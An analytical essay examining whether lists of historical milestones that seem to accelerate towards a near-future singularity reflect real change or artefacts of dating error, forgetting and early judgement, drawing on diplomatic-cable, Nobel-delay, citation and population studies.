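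ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3 steps

The number of distinguishable dates between a and 2a years ago doesn't depend on a. Between 10,000 and 20,000 years ago, the distinguishable dates would be 10,000, 11,000, 12,100 and so on up to about 19,500. Between 100 and 200 years ago, they would be 100, 110, 121 and so on up to about 195. Both periods have room for about seven steps, but each step is roughly a thousand years or more in the older period and a decade or two in the more recent one.

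The table shows what happens if an important event occurs exactly once every ten years.

| Years ago | Shortest gap at the recent end | Events that happened | Events one can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 1,000 years | 1,000 | About 7 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 100 years | 100 | About 7 |
| 100 to 200 | 10 years | 10 | About 7 |
| 10 to 20 | 1 year | 1 | 1 |

From the oldest row to the third, change seems to speed up a hundredfold although the true rate is constant. The density of distinguishable events is about 10.5/a per year, which is the equal-memory rule with a particular constant. The events therefore seem again to converge on the observer's own time, but this does not require anyone to forget anything. The apparent acceleration stops only in the last row, where events are further apart than the dating error and the true rate becomes visible.

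However, a dating error of 10 percent is larger than usual. Huybers and Langmuir (2009) compiled 5,352 dated eruptions from the last 40,000 years. They assumed a 10 percent error only where a source gave none, and called this large compared with most dating errors. IntChron, a database of chronological records, lists two ash layers with errors below 1 percent, one dated to 12,171 years before 2000, give or take 114, and the other to AD 938, give or take 4. With an error of 1 percent, an author could distinguish about 70 events per doubling of age.

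Dating error is also not always a fixed share of age. Radiocarbon ages must be calibrated, or converted into calendar years, using samples of known age. The tree-ring part of the calibration curve now reaches back about 13,900 years, according to *Recent Developments in Calibration for Archaeological and Environmental Samples* (2020), and for some periods it has a value for every year. A well-preserved sample from one of those periods can have a more precise date than a much younger one from a period where the curve is flat.

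Actual finds often lack that precision. A *Reply to* Pelton and colleagues about the extinction of North America's large mammals notes that most radiocarbon dates from the time of the Clovis culture, some 13,000 years ago, have uncertainties spanning centuries. Clovis lasted only a few centuries, so these dates can't establish the order of events within it. Undisturbed layers of sediment sometimes can. But deposits also mix specimens of different ages, which blurs the detail while making long trends easier to see (Terry and Novak 2015).

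Calibration can also bunch together events that were evenly spread. When Capuzzo and colleagues simulated the same number of dated finds for every year, the calibrated total still had a prominent peak around 800 BC, where the calibration curve is steep. Someone looking for turning points in peaks of activity could mistake this peak for a real burst.

The merging effect would produce the same kind of pattern as milestone lists, but it is too weak to explain them on its own. Schmidhuber's list has one entry per doubling of age, far below a ceiling of seven distinguishable events. Dating error would impose that spacing only if events less than a factor of two apart in age could not be told apart, and dates from the last 40,000 years are much more precise than that. Blurring could still matter indirectly. If the distinguishable events are spread evenly across doublings and an author keeps about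 one in seven, the list will have about one per doubling. Authors also merge events they could easily separate, as Sagan did when he gave each second of his calendar one entry, but that is a choice about presentation rather than a limit of the evidence.

### Changes too large to lose

Loss and blurring have little effect on the greatest milestones. Suppose people used an invention at 100 sites 40,000 years ago, and each site had the 1.6 percent chance of survival that the 2009 curve implies. The chance that at least one site survives is about 80 percent. With 1,000 sites it is almost certain, although someone still has to find the surviving site and recognise the evidence. The calculation assumes that sites disappear independently. An invention used only along a coast that the sea later covered could go undetected no matter how many people used it.

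Farming is the clearest example of a change that is almost impossible to miss, because it left villages, storage pits, grinding stones, altered seeds and the bones of domesticated animals over large parts of the world. A 10 percent error could shift a date of 10,000 years ago by 1,000 years either way, but no author would leave farming off a list of milestones for that reason.

Inventions less important than farming are more likely to be missing from the record, especially those that few people used or that were made of wood, hide or fibre. An author in the 2020s can choose among the telegraph, the telephone, radio and television, each with an exact date and a full record, while comparable inventions from 20,000 years ago may have left no trace. This would have little effect on a list confined to changes as large as farming. As an author adds lesser inventions, however, the list will include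 more recent entries simply because evidence of them survives.

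## How well contemporaries judge lasting importance

Recent events leave plenty of evidence, but it doesn't show which of them will still matter in a century. Modis considers this a small problem because he thinks people recognised most milestones instantly. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that nobody could know an event's significance at the time, even with perfect information.

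Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. In 1685 this chronicler could have recorded every detail of Bach's birth in Eisenach, but not that the composer of the St Matthew Passion had been born, because Bach wrote it some forty years later. No record made at the time can fully capture an event's significance, because that significance depends partly on what happens afterwards.

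Contemporaries cannot be certain which events will have lasting importance, but they may still guess well. In Cosmos' *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*, the social scientist Duncan Watts says the full significance of the storming of the Bastille became apparent only months or even years later. But *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a paper Watts co-wrote, says that within days people saw the storming as a legitimate act of popular revolution. The paper set out to measure how often such early impressions hold up.

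### Two million diplomatic cables

The study used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine business such as travel schedules and embassy parties. Decades later, historians selected 1,723 of them, or 0.09 percent, for the department's official record of US foreign policy.

Risi and colleagues estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from 22 labels that its writers could attach, such as a secrecy level or a marking for the attention of the president or secretary of state. They gave each label a positive or negative weight and added up the weights for each cable. This score measures importance only indirectly, since diplomats also mark messages secret to protect sources.

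The researchers then tested how well a high score predicted which cables the historians chose. They used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cables that the historians chose) and recall (the share of chosen cables that the score flagged). A perfect prediction has an F1 of 1. F1 was 0.86 when they mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, though flagging every cable would have given 0.67. It fell to 0.33 with 50 other cables for each chosen one, and to 0.05 on the full collection.

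The table gives the results for 1979 and those of a machine-learning model that stood in for the ideal chronicler. The model used the cables' text as well as their labels.

| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as important | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and later chosen | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
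| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |

The diplomats' labels helped predict which cables the historians would choose, since a flagged cable was about 42 times as likely to be chosen as one picked at random. But 90 percent of the cables the historians chose had not been flagged. Although each unflagged cable had only about one chance in 2,100 of being chosen, there were more than 320,000 of them.

The model did better partly because it learned from the historians' choices among the cables of 1973 to 1978. The historians made those choices decades later, so nobody in 1979 could have used them. Even so, the model missed most of the cables they chose. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative message about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Scholars now see that message as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights, which illustrates Danto's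 point that later events can change the significance of earlier ones.

These figures probably understate how well contemporaries judge events, because they are based on individual cables rather than whole events. Historians who need one cable about a negotiation will leave out others that are just as relevant. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct choices, and counting those as correct would raise its F1 score from 0.14 to 0.24. The diplomats also did well at the top of the scale, where eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia.

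That result is the most relevant to milestone lists, which include only the largest events. It somewhat supports Modis, but being important for American foreign policy is a much lower standard than being one of fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire. Neither the Iranian Revolution nor the invasion of Cambodia is on his list.

### The wait for a Nobel Prize

Scientific discoveries are more like the events on milestone lists, and the Nobel Prize shows when experts formally recognised them. Alfred Nobel's will asked for prizes to reward work from the preceding year, but they rarely have. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between each discovery and its prize.

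| Field | Within 10 years, prizes before 1940 | Within 10 years, prizes after 1985 | Over 20 years, prizes before 1940 | Over 20 years, prizes after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has remained long. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* (2023) reports that it averaged 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine over the previous decade. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) reports lower averages of 18.2 years in physics, 16.0 in chemistry and 16.7 in medicine. But the average prize in its sample dates from the early 1970s, so these figures combine the short waits for early prizes with the longer waits since.

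A long wait doesn't always mean that experts were slow to see a discovery's importance. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s but only detected it in 2012, and the Nobel Prize followed a year later. A queue of deserving discoveries could also lengthen the wait, because each prize can honour at most two. Becattini and colleagues consider a queue less likely than a decline in the number of major discoveries, since the committees would hardly keep exceptional recent work waiting while they honoured lesser work from the past. However, the averages may understate the delay because they leave out discoveries whose discoverers died before a committee recognised them.

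The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. The 2023 medicine prize came less than three years after the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, but it honoured research that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published in 2005.

Modis's own milestones won Nobel Prizes sooner than average. His entry for the middle of the twentieth century combines nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor. The discovery of nuclear fission (1938) won the chemistry prize for 1944, the transistor (1947) won the physics prize in 1956, and the structure of DNA (1953) won the medicine prize in 1962. All three waits were under ten years, which supports his claim that people recognise great discoveries quickly.

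But even if contemporaries recognise great discoveries quickly, they also honour lesser ones, so early recognition isn't a reliable sign of greatness. In 1912 the physics prize went to Gustaf Dalén for automatic regulators for gas lamps in lighthouses and buoys. Einstein had published special relativity seven years earlier but never received a prize for it; his own prize was for explaining the photoelectric effect. In the cables study's terms, Modis's claim is about recall, while the criticism that recent events are judged too early is mainly about precision.

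### Papers that found readers late

Citations show how quickly scientists take up work that never wins a prize. Researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if it attracts little notice for years and then becomes widely cited. According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), well-cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years, and delayed recognition is fairly rare. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty.

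Such estimates depend on how long a paper must sleep and how many citations must follow. To avoid choosing those limits, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its best year. Their beauty coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below that line in each year:

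B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication and ℓ_t is the height of the line. Suppose a paper has no citations in years 0 to 4 and ten in year 5. The line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so B is 20. A paper whose yearly citations start at zero and rise by two each year follows the line and has a B of zero.

Ke and colleagues examined 22 million papers and found a continuous range of values, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. They concluded that the phenomenon is far from exceptional. This is compatible with odds of one in a thousand, because scientists publish so many papers that even that small share amounts to thousands.

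Citations of the fifteen papers with the highest values took off between 46 and 101 years after publication, with a median of 67. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete took off in 1994. Another, a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, took off in 2007, three years after physicists reported isolating the related material graphene. For about 80 percent of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. So these papers often became important because another field found a use for them, which broadly fits Danto's argument.

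The coefficient may also have a recency bias. Thirteen of the top fifteen papers woke between 1994 and 2007, close to the end of the data in 2011. Scientists were publishing many more papers by then, so an old paper could collect more citations a year even if it hadn't become more important relative to others. Ke and colleagues warn against comparing papers of different ages too closely. Most of the fifteen also concern laboratory methods, materials or statistical techniques, and none would be an obvious choice for a list of fourteen milestones. The study therefore shows that experts can overlook useful work for decades, but it doesn't show that they overlook changes as large as the steam engine.

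### Which way the error runs

Precision and recall determine whether the recent events that an author overrates outnumber the ones that the author overlooks. If a list contains H events of lasting importance, its total length is H divided by precision, and the number it should have contained is H divided by recall. The ratio of the actual length to the correct one is therefore

recall / precision

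The diplomats flagged 770 cables and the historians chose 168, so the ratio for the diplomats' labels is 10.1/2.2, or about 4.6. For the trained model, the ratio is about 1.2.

Risi and colleagues flagged every cable above the score cut-off that gave the highest F1 score, so the nearly fivefold overcount doesn't show that contemporaries overcount important events by that much. If they had flagged exactly 168 cables, false alarms would have equalled misses, however good or bad the diplomats' judgement was. The direction of the error depends on how many recent events an author includes, not on how accurately the author picks them.

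Modis calculates the pace of change only from the dates of milestones. Suppose the 1990s contained one event of lasting importance, but an author instead lists another from that decade that later generations will forget. The gaps between milestones would hardly change. Misjudging importance makes change seem to accelerate only if it leads the author to include too many recent events, for example by holding them to a lower standard of importance than older ones.

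The two kinds of evidence support opposite conclusions. People readily call events historic, and when Risi and colleagues searched the web for "historic moment", they found more than 100 uses a month. An author who relied on such claims would fill the last few decades of a list with events that mostly won't be considered important later.

An author who listed only discoveries that had already won Nobel Prizes would include too few recent ones. If physicists made one prizeworthy discovery a year, and the waiting times for prizes awarded since 1985 applied to all of them, at most 15 percent of the discoveries from the last ten years would have a prize by now, and at most 40 percent of those from the ten years before. The list would then show physics slowing down sharply even though the true rate was constant.

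The effect of early judgement depends on how long an author waits before adding an event to a list, and Modis has been both strict about waiting and quick to add events.

### The milestones that did not appear

Modis was strict in 2020, finding none of the milestones needed in 2008, 2015 and 2018 to continue the exponential trend. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he moved the first date to 2009 and added 2020 and 2021. He wrote that there had been many small milestones in the previous 25 years, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

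When Modis first gave this verdict, the three missing milestones would have been about twelve, five and two years old. Many discoveries that later won a Nobel Prize had not yet won it at those ages. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which Scientific American cites as an example of quick recognition, took eight years to win one. An event from 2015 or 2018 could therefore have been a milestone even if no one was sure of it in 2020.

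However, late recognition can't explain why the curve he was testing failed. The curve fitted all future milestones into about 26 years, so it predicted infinitely many by about 2021. People may have overlooked one or two, but not infinitely many.

Modis's verdict is less secure against Korotayev's curve, which fits the same list and converges in 2029. On that curve, the gap to the next milestone is the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054. Starting from the internet in 1995, the next milestones fall near 2012, 2020 and 2024. Only the first two were due when Modis wrote his 2022 paper. A supporter of the curve could propose CRISPR, which dates from 2012, and the first mRNA vaccines, from 2020. The lack of agreed milestones in 2022 was weak evidence against the curve, but these two proposals would also be weak support for it, because events that fit are easy to find.

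### AI as a two-year-old milestone

Modis was much quicker to accept AI. He had found no milestones in the quarter-century after the internet, but the paper that added AI to his list appeared in *Complexity* in May 2025, only about two years after the date he assigned to the milestone. Most Nobel Prizes are awarded longer after the discovery than that.

The acceleration in his list since about 1900 depends entirely on the AI entry, which comes 28 years after the internet. Without it, the last two gaps are both 46 years. AI is too recent for anyone to have judged its importance in hindsight.

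AI may still prove important in the long run. The diplomats' highest-scoring cables mostly concerned events that historians still consider important, and few recent developments have attracted as much attention as AI. The Nobel committees also recognised it in 2024. The chemistry prize went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for a program that predicts protein structures, which they had presented in 2020. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks from the 1980s.

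Those prizes suggest that the milestone's date is less certain than its importance. A later historian might date AI to the 1980s, to the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, to the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's chatbots, or to the spread of the chatbots themselves. Modis chose 2023 because he dates milestones by when society began to feel their impact. He doesn't apply this rule consistently, since he dates his combined entry for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to 1949, four years before anyone described the structure of DNA. If he dated AI by its technical breakthroughs, it would fall in 2012 or 2017, within the period he had declared empty.

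Future historians could also merge AI with the internet or even the transistor into one entry on computing, as Schmidhuber's list groups printing, the voyages of exploration and the Reformation. AI would then be just as important but would no longer shorten the last gap.

Modis's forecast offers a partial test. In his 2026 paper, he expects the next milestone around 2050 and thinks it will add less complexity than AI. If it came in 2030, the gap after AI would be seven years rather than 27, and by his formula AI would have added almost four times as much complexity as he predicts. That would contradict his claim that complexity is peaking about now. But anyone running the test in 2030 would have to decide whether an event that had just happened belonged on the list.

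## Lists and forecasts made in earlier periods

People have made forecasts like Modis's for more than a century, and some of the dates they gave have already passed. Comparing the forecast dates also helps test whether the acceleration is real, regardless of what happened on those dates. If it is real, forecasters in every period should arrive at about the same convergence date, but if it is an effect of perspective, each should arrive at a date not far ahead of their own time.

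The two explanations predict different gaps between the year of writing and the convergence date. If the true date were 2029, an author in 1765 should have found it 264 years away, an author in 1909 should have found it 120 years away, and one in 2005 should have found it 24 years away. Under the forgetting rule that reproduces Schmidhuber's list, all three would have expected convergence 34 years after the year in which they wrote.

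### Henry Adams's law of squares

The American historian Henry Adams calculated such a date in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909. After Henry's death, his brother Brooks published it in a 1919 collection, *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

Adams treated human thought as a substance that changes phase abruptly, as ice becomes water and water becomes steam when heated enough. In his account, thought speeds up within a phase until it can no longer continue in the old direction, and then a new phase begins. He started from the shift from religious to mechanical thinking between 1500 and 1700, which he believed nobody disputed, and dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600. He suggested that another phase had begun around 1900, with electromagnetism and the discovery of radium, so the Mechanical Phase would have lasted 300 years.

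To find the rate of acceleration, Adams first compared thought to a comet falling towards the sun, but the comet sped up too slowly to match his estimate that the power available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. He then turned to what he called the electric law of squares, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the previous phase's, as in 6, 36 and 1,296. The length of each phase in years is the square root of the previous phase's length.

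Adams treated the years from 1600 to 1900 as a single phase and assumed that each phase lasted the square root of the previous one's length in years. The Religious Phase before 1600 must therefore have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after 1900 would last √300 years, which Adams rounded to 17.5, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of √17.5, or about four years, would then bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams didn't claim to know what would follow. Thought might stand still indefinitely, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour.

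Adams took only the 300 years from history and derived the other three lengths from the formula. He did not list events and measure the gaps between them, so his essay contains no crowded list that perspective could have distorted. The essay can still show how soon a historian in 1909 expected the series to end, though this depends on when the Mechanical Phase ended. Adams suggested that a physicist might say mechanical thinking had peaked around 1870, or might want to wait another fifty or a hundred years before declaring the phase over. The table applies his rule to each of these dates.

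| End of Mechanical Phase | Its length in years | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 1950 | 350 | 18.7 | 4.3 | 1973 |
| 2000 | 400 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 2024 |

Adams gave the last date as about 2025 and said the extra hundred years had a negligible effect on the final term. The Ethereal Phase does lengthen by only about four months, but the series ends more than a century later. With the earliest end date, thought would have reached its limit 19 years before he wrote.

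The results also depend on the unit of time, because taking the square root of a duration in decades gives a different length of time from taking it in years. In decades, the Mechanical Phase lasts 30, the next phase √30 or 5.5, and the one after that 2.3, so the series ends in 1978. In months, it ends in 1905. The length of the Religious Phase changes too, from 90,000 years when calculated in years to 9,000 in decades and more than a million in months. Adams noted that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years since human thought began, so the version in years looked plausible, but the rule gives no reason to choose years over another unit.

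Korotayev describes the essay as apparently the earliest attempt to calculate a singularity from human history. Strictly speaking, Adams's rule doesn't produce a singularity. If we keep taking square roots, the phases after the Ethereal last about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. The lengths approach one year but never fall below it, so their sum grows without limit. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped after the fourth phase.

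Brooks Adams still treated his brother Henry's forecast as a success. In his introduction to *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he recalled predicting a worldwide catastrophe for about 1930 and wrote that it "actually came in 1914". He then matched Henry's date of 1917 with America's entry into the war and thought Henry's other date, 1921, had become easier to believe. But Henry had predicted a change in the form of thought, not a declaration of war, and matches this loose can be found for almost any date.

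Henry Adams's judgement of his own time holds up better than his arithmetic. He thought a later generation might regard 1900 as the sharpest change of direction the human mind had ever made. Modis's lists, written about a century later, also include modern physics as a milestone from around 1900, which suggests that Adams was not simply overrating a recent event, even though radium had been discovered only about ten years before he wrote. But he named his final phase after the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, although Einstein had shown in 1905 that physics could do without it.

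### Priestley's crowded centuries

In 1765 the chemist Joseph Priestley published his *Chart of Biography*, a wall chart about three feet wide that shows the lives of more than two thousand notable people as horizontal lines, from 1200 BC onwards. According to Emily Thomas, in *The Philosophy of Joseph Priestley's 1765 Timeline*, he was pleased to find the chart's last two centuries "full" of men of merit. He took this as a kind of security that knowledge would keep spreading and that the future would contain no more "great chasms" without eminent thinkers.

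Priestley also considered the objection that critics now raise against milestone lists. According to the University of Oregon's digital edition of his chart, he answered that the crowding on the right reflects modern progress and is not simply an artefact of how he collected the names.

Sheps (1999), in *Joseph Priestley's Time Charts*, explains that Priestley studied history as a religious duty because he thought it revealed God's plan for human improvement. He expected every later generation to surpass his own. He also believed that humanity was moving towards the second coming of Christ, but he based this on biblical prophecy and did not calculate a date from the chart. Like Schmidhuber, Priestley found a pattern in history that he hoped to find, but Schmidhuber warned his readers about this.

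Priestley's even time scale makes the crowding easy to see. Most earlier chronologies stretched or compressed time to suit the material. The mapmaker Thomas Jefferys, whose chart of 1753 probably inspired Priestley's, used four different scales. John Blair wanted to space the years evenly in his tables of 1754 but couldn't do so all the way back to the Creation, because chronologers knew so little about the early periods that many pages would have been blank. Priestley avoided the emptiest stretch by starting in 1200 BC.

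The names could provide a test if someone counted them by century. *Biographies*, a dataset compiled from the editions of 1764 and 1778, has 2,418 entries with dates of birth and death. The table shows the share of names expected in the two centuries before 1765 under three assumptions, if names follow the same rules as milestones.

| Assumption | Density of names | Share from 1565 to 1765 |
|---|---|---|
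| Steady rate, complete record | Constant | 7% |
| Real acceleration towards 2029 | 1/(2029 − year) | 23% |
| Steady rate, with forgetting | 1/(age in 1765 + 34) | 43% |

Priestley's word "full" could describe either of the last two. Even an exact count would need careful interpretation, because more people were alive in 1700 than in 1200 BC, and Priestley admitted that he had perhaps included too many Englishmen. A rule based on age alone would make names steadily scarcer further back in time, so it would not produce the chasms he mentions or the chart's cluster of philosophers in classical Greece.

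Printing also complicates the test. Priestley's two full centuries came soon after printed books had spread across Europe, making it much easier for a scholar's name to survive. An author in 1765 and an author today would therefore both find more names after 1500. This is a form of record loss, but its date doesn't depend on when the author is writing. Comparing lists from different periods can expose a bias that moves with the author, such as salience or early judgement, but it can't distinguish a permanent improvement in the records from real acceleration.

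Other old chronologies would allow similar counts. Jacques Barbeu-Dubourg's *Chronographie Universelle* (1753), a paper scroll 16 metres long, also spaces its dates evenly. Blair's tables would be even more useful, because publishers were still issuing revised editions in 1856. If the later editions have fewer entries for the decades before 1754 than Blair's original, this would show that editors dropped events as they became less recent.

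### Convergence dates by year of writing

The table compares the forecasts that have a date. It includes one by Sergey Grinchenko, who, according to Korotayev, calculated in 2001 that the convergence date had been 1981. For the refits, the table uses the year of the original list as the year of writing, because Korotayev added no later events when he analysed the lists in 2018. Modis's exponential curve has no explicit convergence date, but all its future milestones would have occurred by about 2021.

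| Forecast | Year of writing | Convergence date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, Mechanical Phase to 1900 | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
| Adams, Mechanical Phase to 2000 | 1909 | 2025 | 116 |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 | −20 |
| Modis, exponential fit | 2002 | 2021 | 19 |
| Korotayev's refit of the list used by Modis and Kurzweil | 2002 | 2029 | 27 |
| Panov's own calculation | 2005 | 2004 | −1 |
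| Korotayev's refit of Panov's list | 2005 | 2027 | 22 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 | 34 |

Neither of Adams's dates is good evidence, because both depend on a phase boundary that he was free to move. The first fits the perspective explanation, since he wrote roughly a century before the others and his date is roughly a century earlier than most of theirs. The second, 2025, fits a fixed point equally well, since it is close to both of Korotayev's refits, as Korotayev points out. But Adams reached 2025 by adding a round hundred years to the Mechanical Phase, and adding fifty would have given 1973.

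We also can't tell from the six modern forecasts whether the predicted date shifts with the time of writing. The forecasts were written within five years of one another, but their dates span 59 years. Panov and Korotayev got dates 23 years apart from essentially the same list. Differences in method can therefore easily hide a shift of a few decades, and we would need lists written much further apart to detect one.

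Modis's two lists allow a comparison over a shorter period with the method held constant. His 2002 list ends with milestones in 1950 and 1995, and his 2025 list adds AI in 2023. If each gap is half the previous one, the time remaining after the last milestone equals the last gap, so the first list converges in 2040 and the second in 2051. With the newer list's average ratio of 2.4 between successive ages, the dates are 2027 and 2043. The convergence date therefore moved by 11 to 16 years in the 23 years between the lists. This falls between no movement, as expected if the convergence point is fixed, and 23 years, as expected if the acceleration is purely an effect of perspective. The result depends entirely on the AI entry, which was two years old when Modis added it.

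The clearest cases of a convergence date that stayed the same come from population and economic data rather than milestone lists. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of the world's population and got a date in November 2026, 66 years ahead. Korotayev found nearly the same date in milestone lists compiled four decades later, although he warns that such a close match must be largely coincidence. Rein Taagepera's 1976 calculation from world economic output gave 2005, and so did a later one by Korotayev and his colleagues from figures published in 2001. These results suggest that some of the acceleration was real, but they don't show that milestone lists are free of bias, because a population estimate doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what is important enough to include.

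### Why a shortened modern list is not an old one

Few old lists are available, and a modern list with everything after 1500 deleted may be a poor substitute. If the convergence date recalculated from the shortened list stayed near 2030, the acceleration would seem to have been visible all along.

But a list produced entirely by forgetting would also pass this test. The chronicler in the year 2000, whose country has one important event every ten years, lists 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 and 1900. If the list is cut off after 1600, the remaining gaps are 800 and 400 years. If the gaps keep halving, the convergence date is still 2000, even though important events never became more frequent. The chronicler's predecessor, who followed the same rule in 1500, found a convergence date of 1500.

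A list written in 2000 and cut off at 1500 is no substitute for a list written in 1500. It leaves out whatever people in 1500 considered important but later generations forgot, and its entries are already spaced to suit an observer in 2000. Schmidhuber's computing series still points to 2040 when cut off at 1940, but this doesn't show that the acceleration is real, because he chose the entries for 1640, 1840 and 1940 when he already knew about the World Wide Web.

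### Which old forecasts survive

The forecasts we know about are also not a fair sample. A historian who predicts that thought will reach its limit in twelve years is more likely to attract readers than one who expects the same in 300 years, or who finds no acceleration at all. If near dates are more memorable, the surviving forecasts will suggest that every generation expected convergence in its own time, even if most authors didn't.

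Hindsight can also favour the opposite conclusion. A forecast that happens to agree with modern results is more likely to be quoted than those whose dates passed uneventfully. Adams mentioned 2025 in passing, to illustrate how little the extra century mattered to the last term of his series. The date would probably attract little notice today if Korotayev's calculations hadn't produced 2027 and 2029.

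## Attempts to correct the lists, and measures that do not count milestones

Too few old lists survive to measure recency bias directly, so several authors have tried to remove it from modern data. Some end their data well before the present, and others divide the number of events by the number of people alive at the time. A few researchers avoid lists and look for acceleration in fossils, population figures or economic output.

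### Stopping in 1950

The political scientist Charles Murray, in *Human Accomplishment* (2003), tried to identify the people and events that mattered most in the arts and sciences between 800 BC and 1950. For each field he gathered a dozen or more histories, encyclopedias and biographical dictionaries. A person counted as a "significant figure" if at least half of these sources mentioned them, and 4,002 people qualified. Murray scored each person from 1 to 100 based on their share of the space in the sources. For the sciences he also compiled a list of events in the same way.

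Murray stopped at 1950 because he thought judgements about newer work were little better than guesses. The cutoff reduces the problem of early judgement, but by less than the date suggests. One art history he used to illustrate his scoring was published in 1975, only 25 years after the cutoff.

The cut-off does less to correct for gradual forgetting, which affects events of every age. Under the equal-memory rule, an author in 2000 remembers three times as many events per year from around 1950 as from around 1850, because the older events are 150 years old and the newer ones 50. Deleting everything after 1950 does not change that ratio.

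Murray knew that some bias would remain. He calls it epochcentric bias, a term from Dean Simonton, who studies historical greatness statistically, and he accepts that attention to an event fades with time for reasons unrelated to its importance. He is "not sure" how much of the bias survives his cut-off. He comes closest to testing this in *Measuring Achievement* (2003), an article that uses the same data. There he asks readers to imagine his graph ending in 1900 and says its overall shape would not change. But a list shaped entirely by forgetting would also pass this test, as the shortened chronicle of the year 2000 did.

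He also checked whether his sources agree by estimating, for each inventory, how closely scores from one half of the sources would match scores from the other half. The median correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Another selection of late twentieth-century reference works would therefore produce nearly the same scores, but pooling sources does not remove a bias they share, and it did not do so in Modis's and Kurzweil's collections. *Accomplishment––or Fame*, a review of the book in First Things, questions what such scores measure.

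Murray's own sources could provide a better test, because they appeared over several decades. If the later ones give less space to 1900–1950 than the earlier ones do, the difference would be an estimate of how fast the extra attention fades.

### Accomplishment per head

Half of Murray's significant figures appear after 1800, in the last 5 percent of the period he covers. But the population also rose steeply, so he also calculated the number of significant figures per 10 million people. France, for example, had 35.7 million inhabitants in 1850 and produced 54 significant figures between 1850 and 1870, a rate of 15.1 per 10 million.

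In Europe, the United States and Canada, the number of significant figures rose rapidly from 1700 to 1950, but the number per head generally declined from some point in the nineteenth century. Among individual fields, mathematics did best between the late 1500s and the end of the 1600s, and technology between about 1760 and 1880, while medicine was still improving in 1950.

Recency bias can't easily explain a decline. If reference works give recent people too much attention, the true rate for 1950 was lower than the measured one, and the fall since the nineteenth century was steeper. Murray makes this point and says that any remaining bias gives his argument a margin of error.

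The margin disappears if his method instead undercounts recent people. Murray considers this possibility and two others: the supply of talented people may not keep up with population, and the market for new work may become saturated. A reader in a country of 100 million has no more time to read novels than a reader in a country of 10 million, so the larger country may not need ten times as many famous novelists.

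### Huebner's count of innovations

The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a much longer list of 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century, taken from Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's reference work *The History of Science and Technology*. He calculated the number of events per year for every billion people in the world. The highest ten-year average came around 1845. Huebner then fitted a modified bell curve to the yearly figures, which peaks in 1873.

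He concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further inventions would not be worth their cost. He estimated that the world had reached 85 percent of that limit in 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

The table uses the constants Huebner prints for his curve and his population figures.

| | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 1.625 billion | 6.12 billion |
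| Events per year per billion people | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| Events per year | 26 | 36 |

Innovations per head fell by 62 percent over the century, but the total number rose by 42 percent. On the same curve, the total per year peaks around 1980, at about 41. In 2002, Modis used his milestones to put the peak at a similar date, around 1990. So Huebner and Modis date the peak more than a century apart mainly because Huebner divides by population and Modis does not.

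As with Murray, recency bias would work against the finding. Bunch and Hellemans published their book in 2004, when the events of the 1990s were still fresh, and they seem to have applied a lower standard to recent events. Huebner points out that they list 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He argues that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper.

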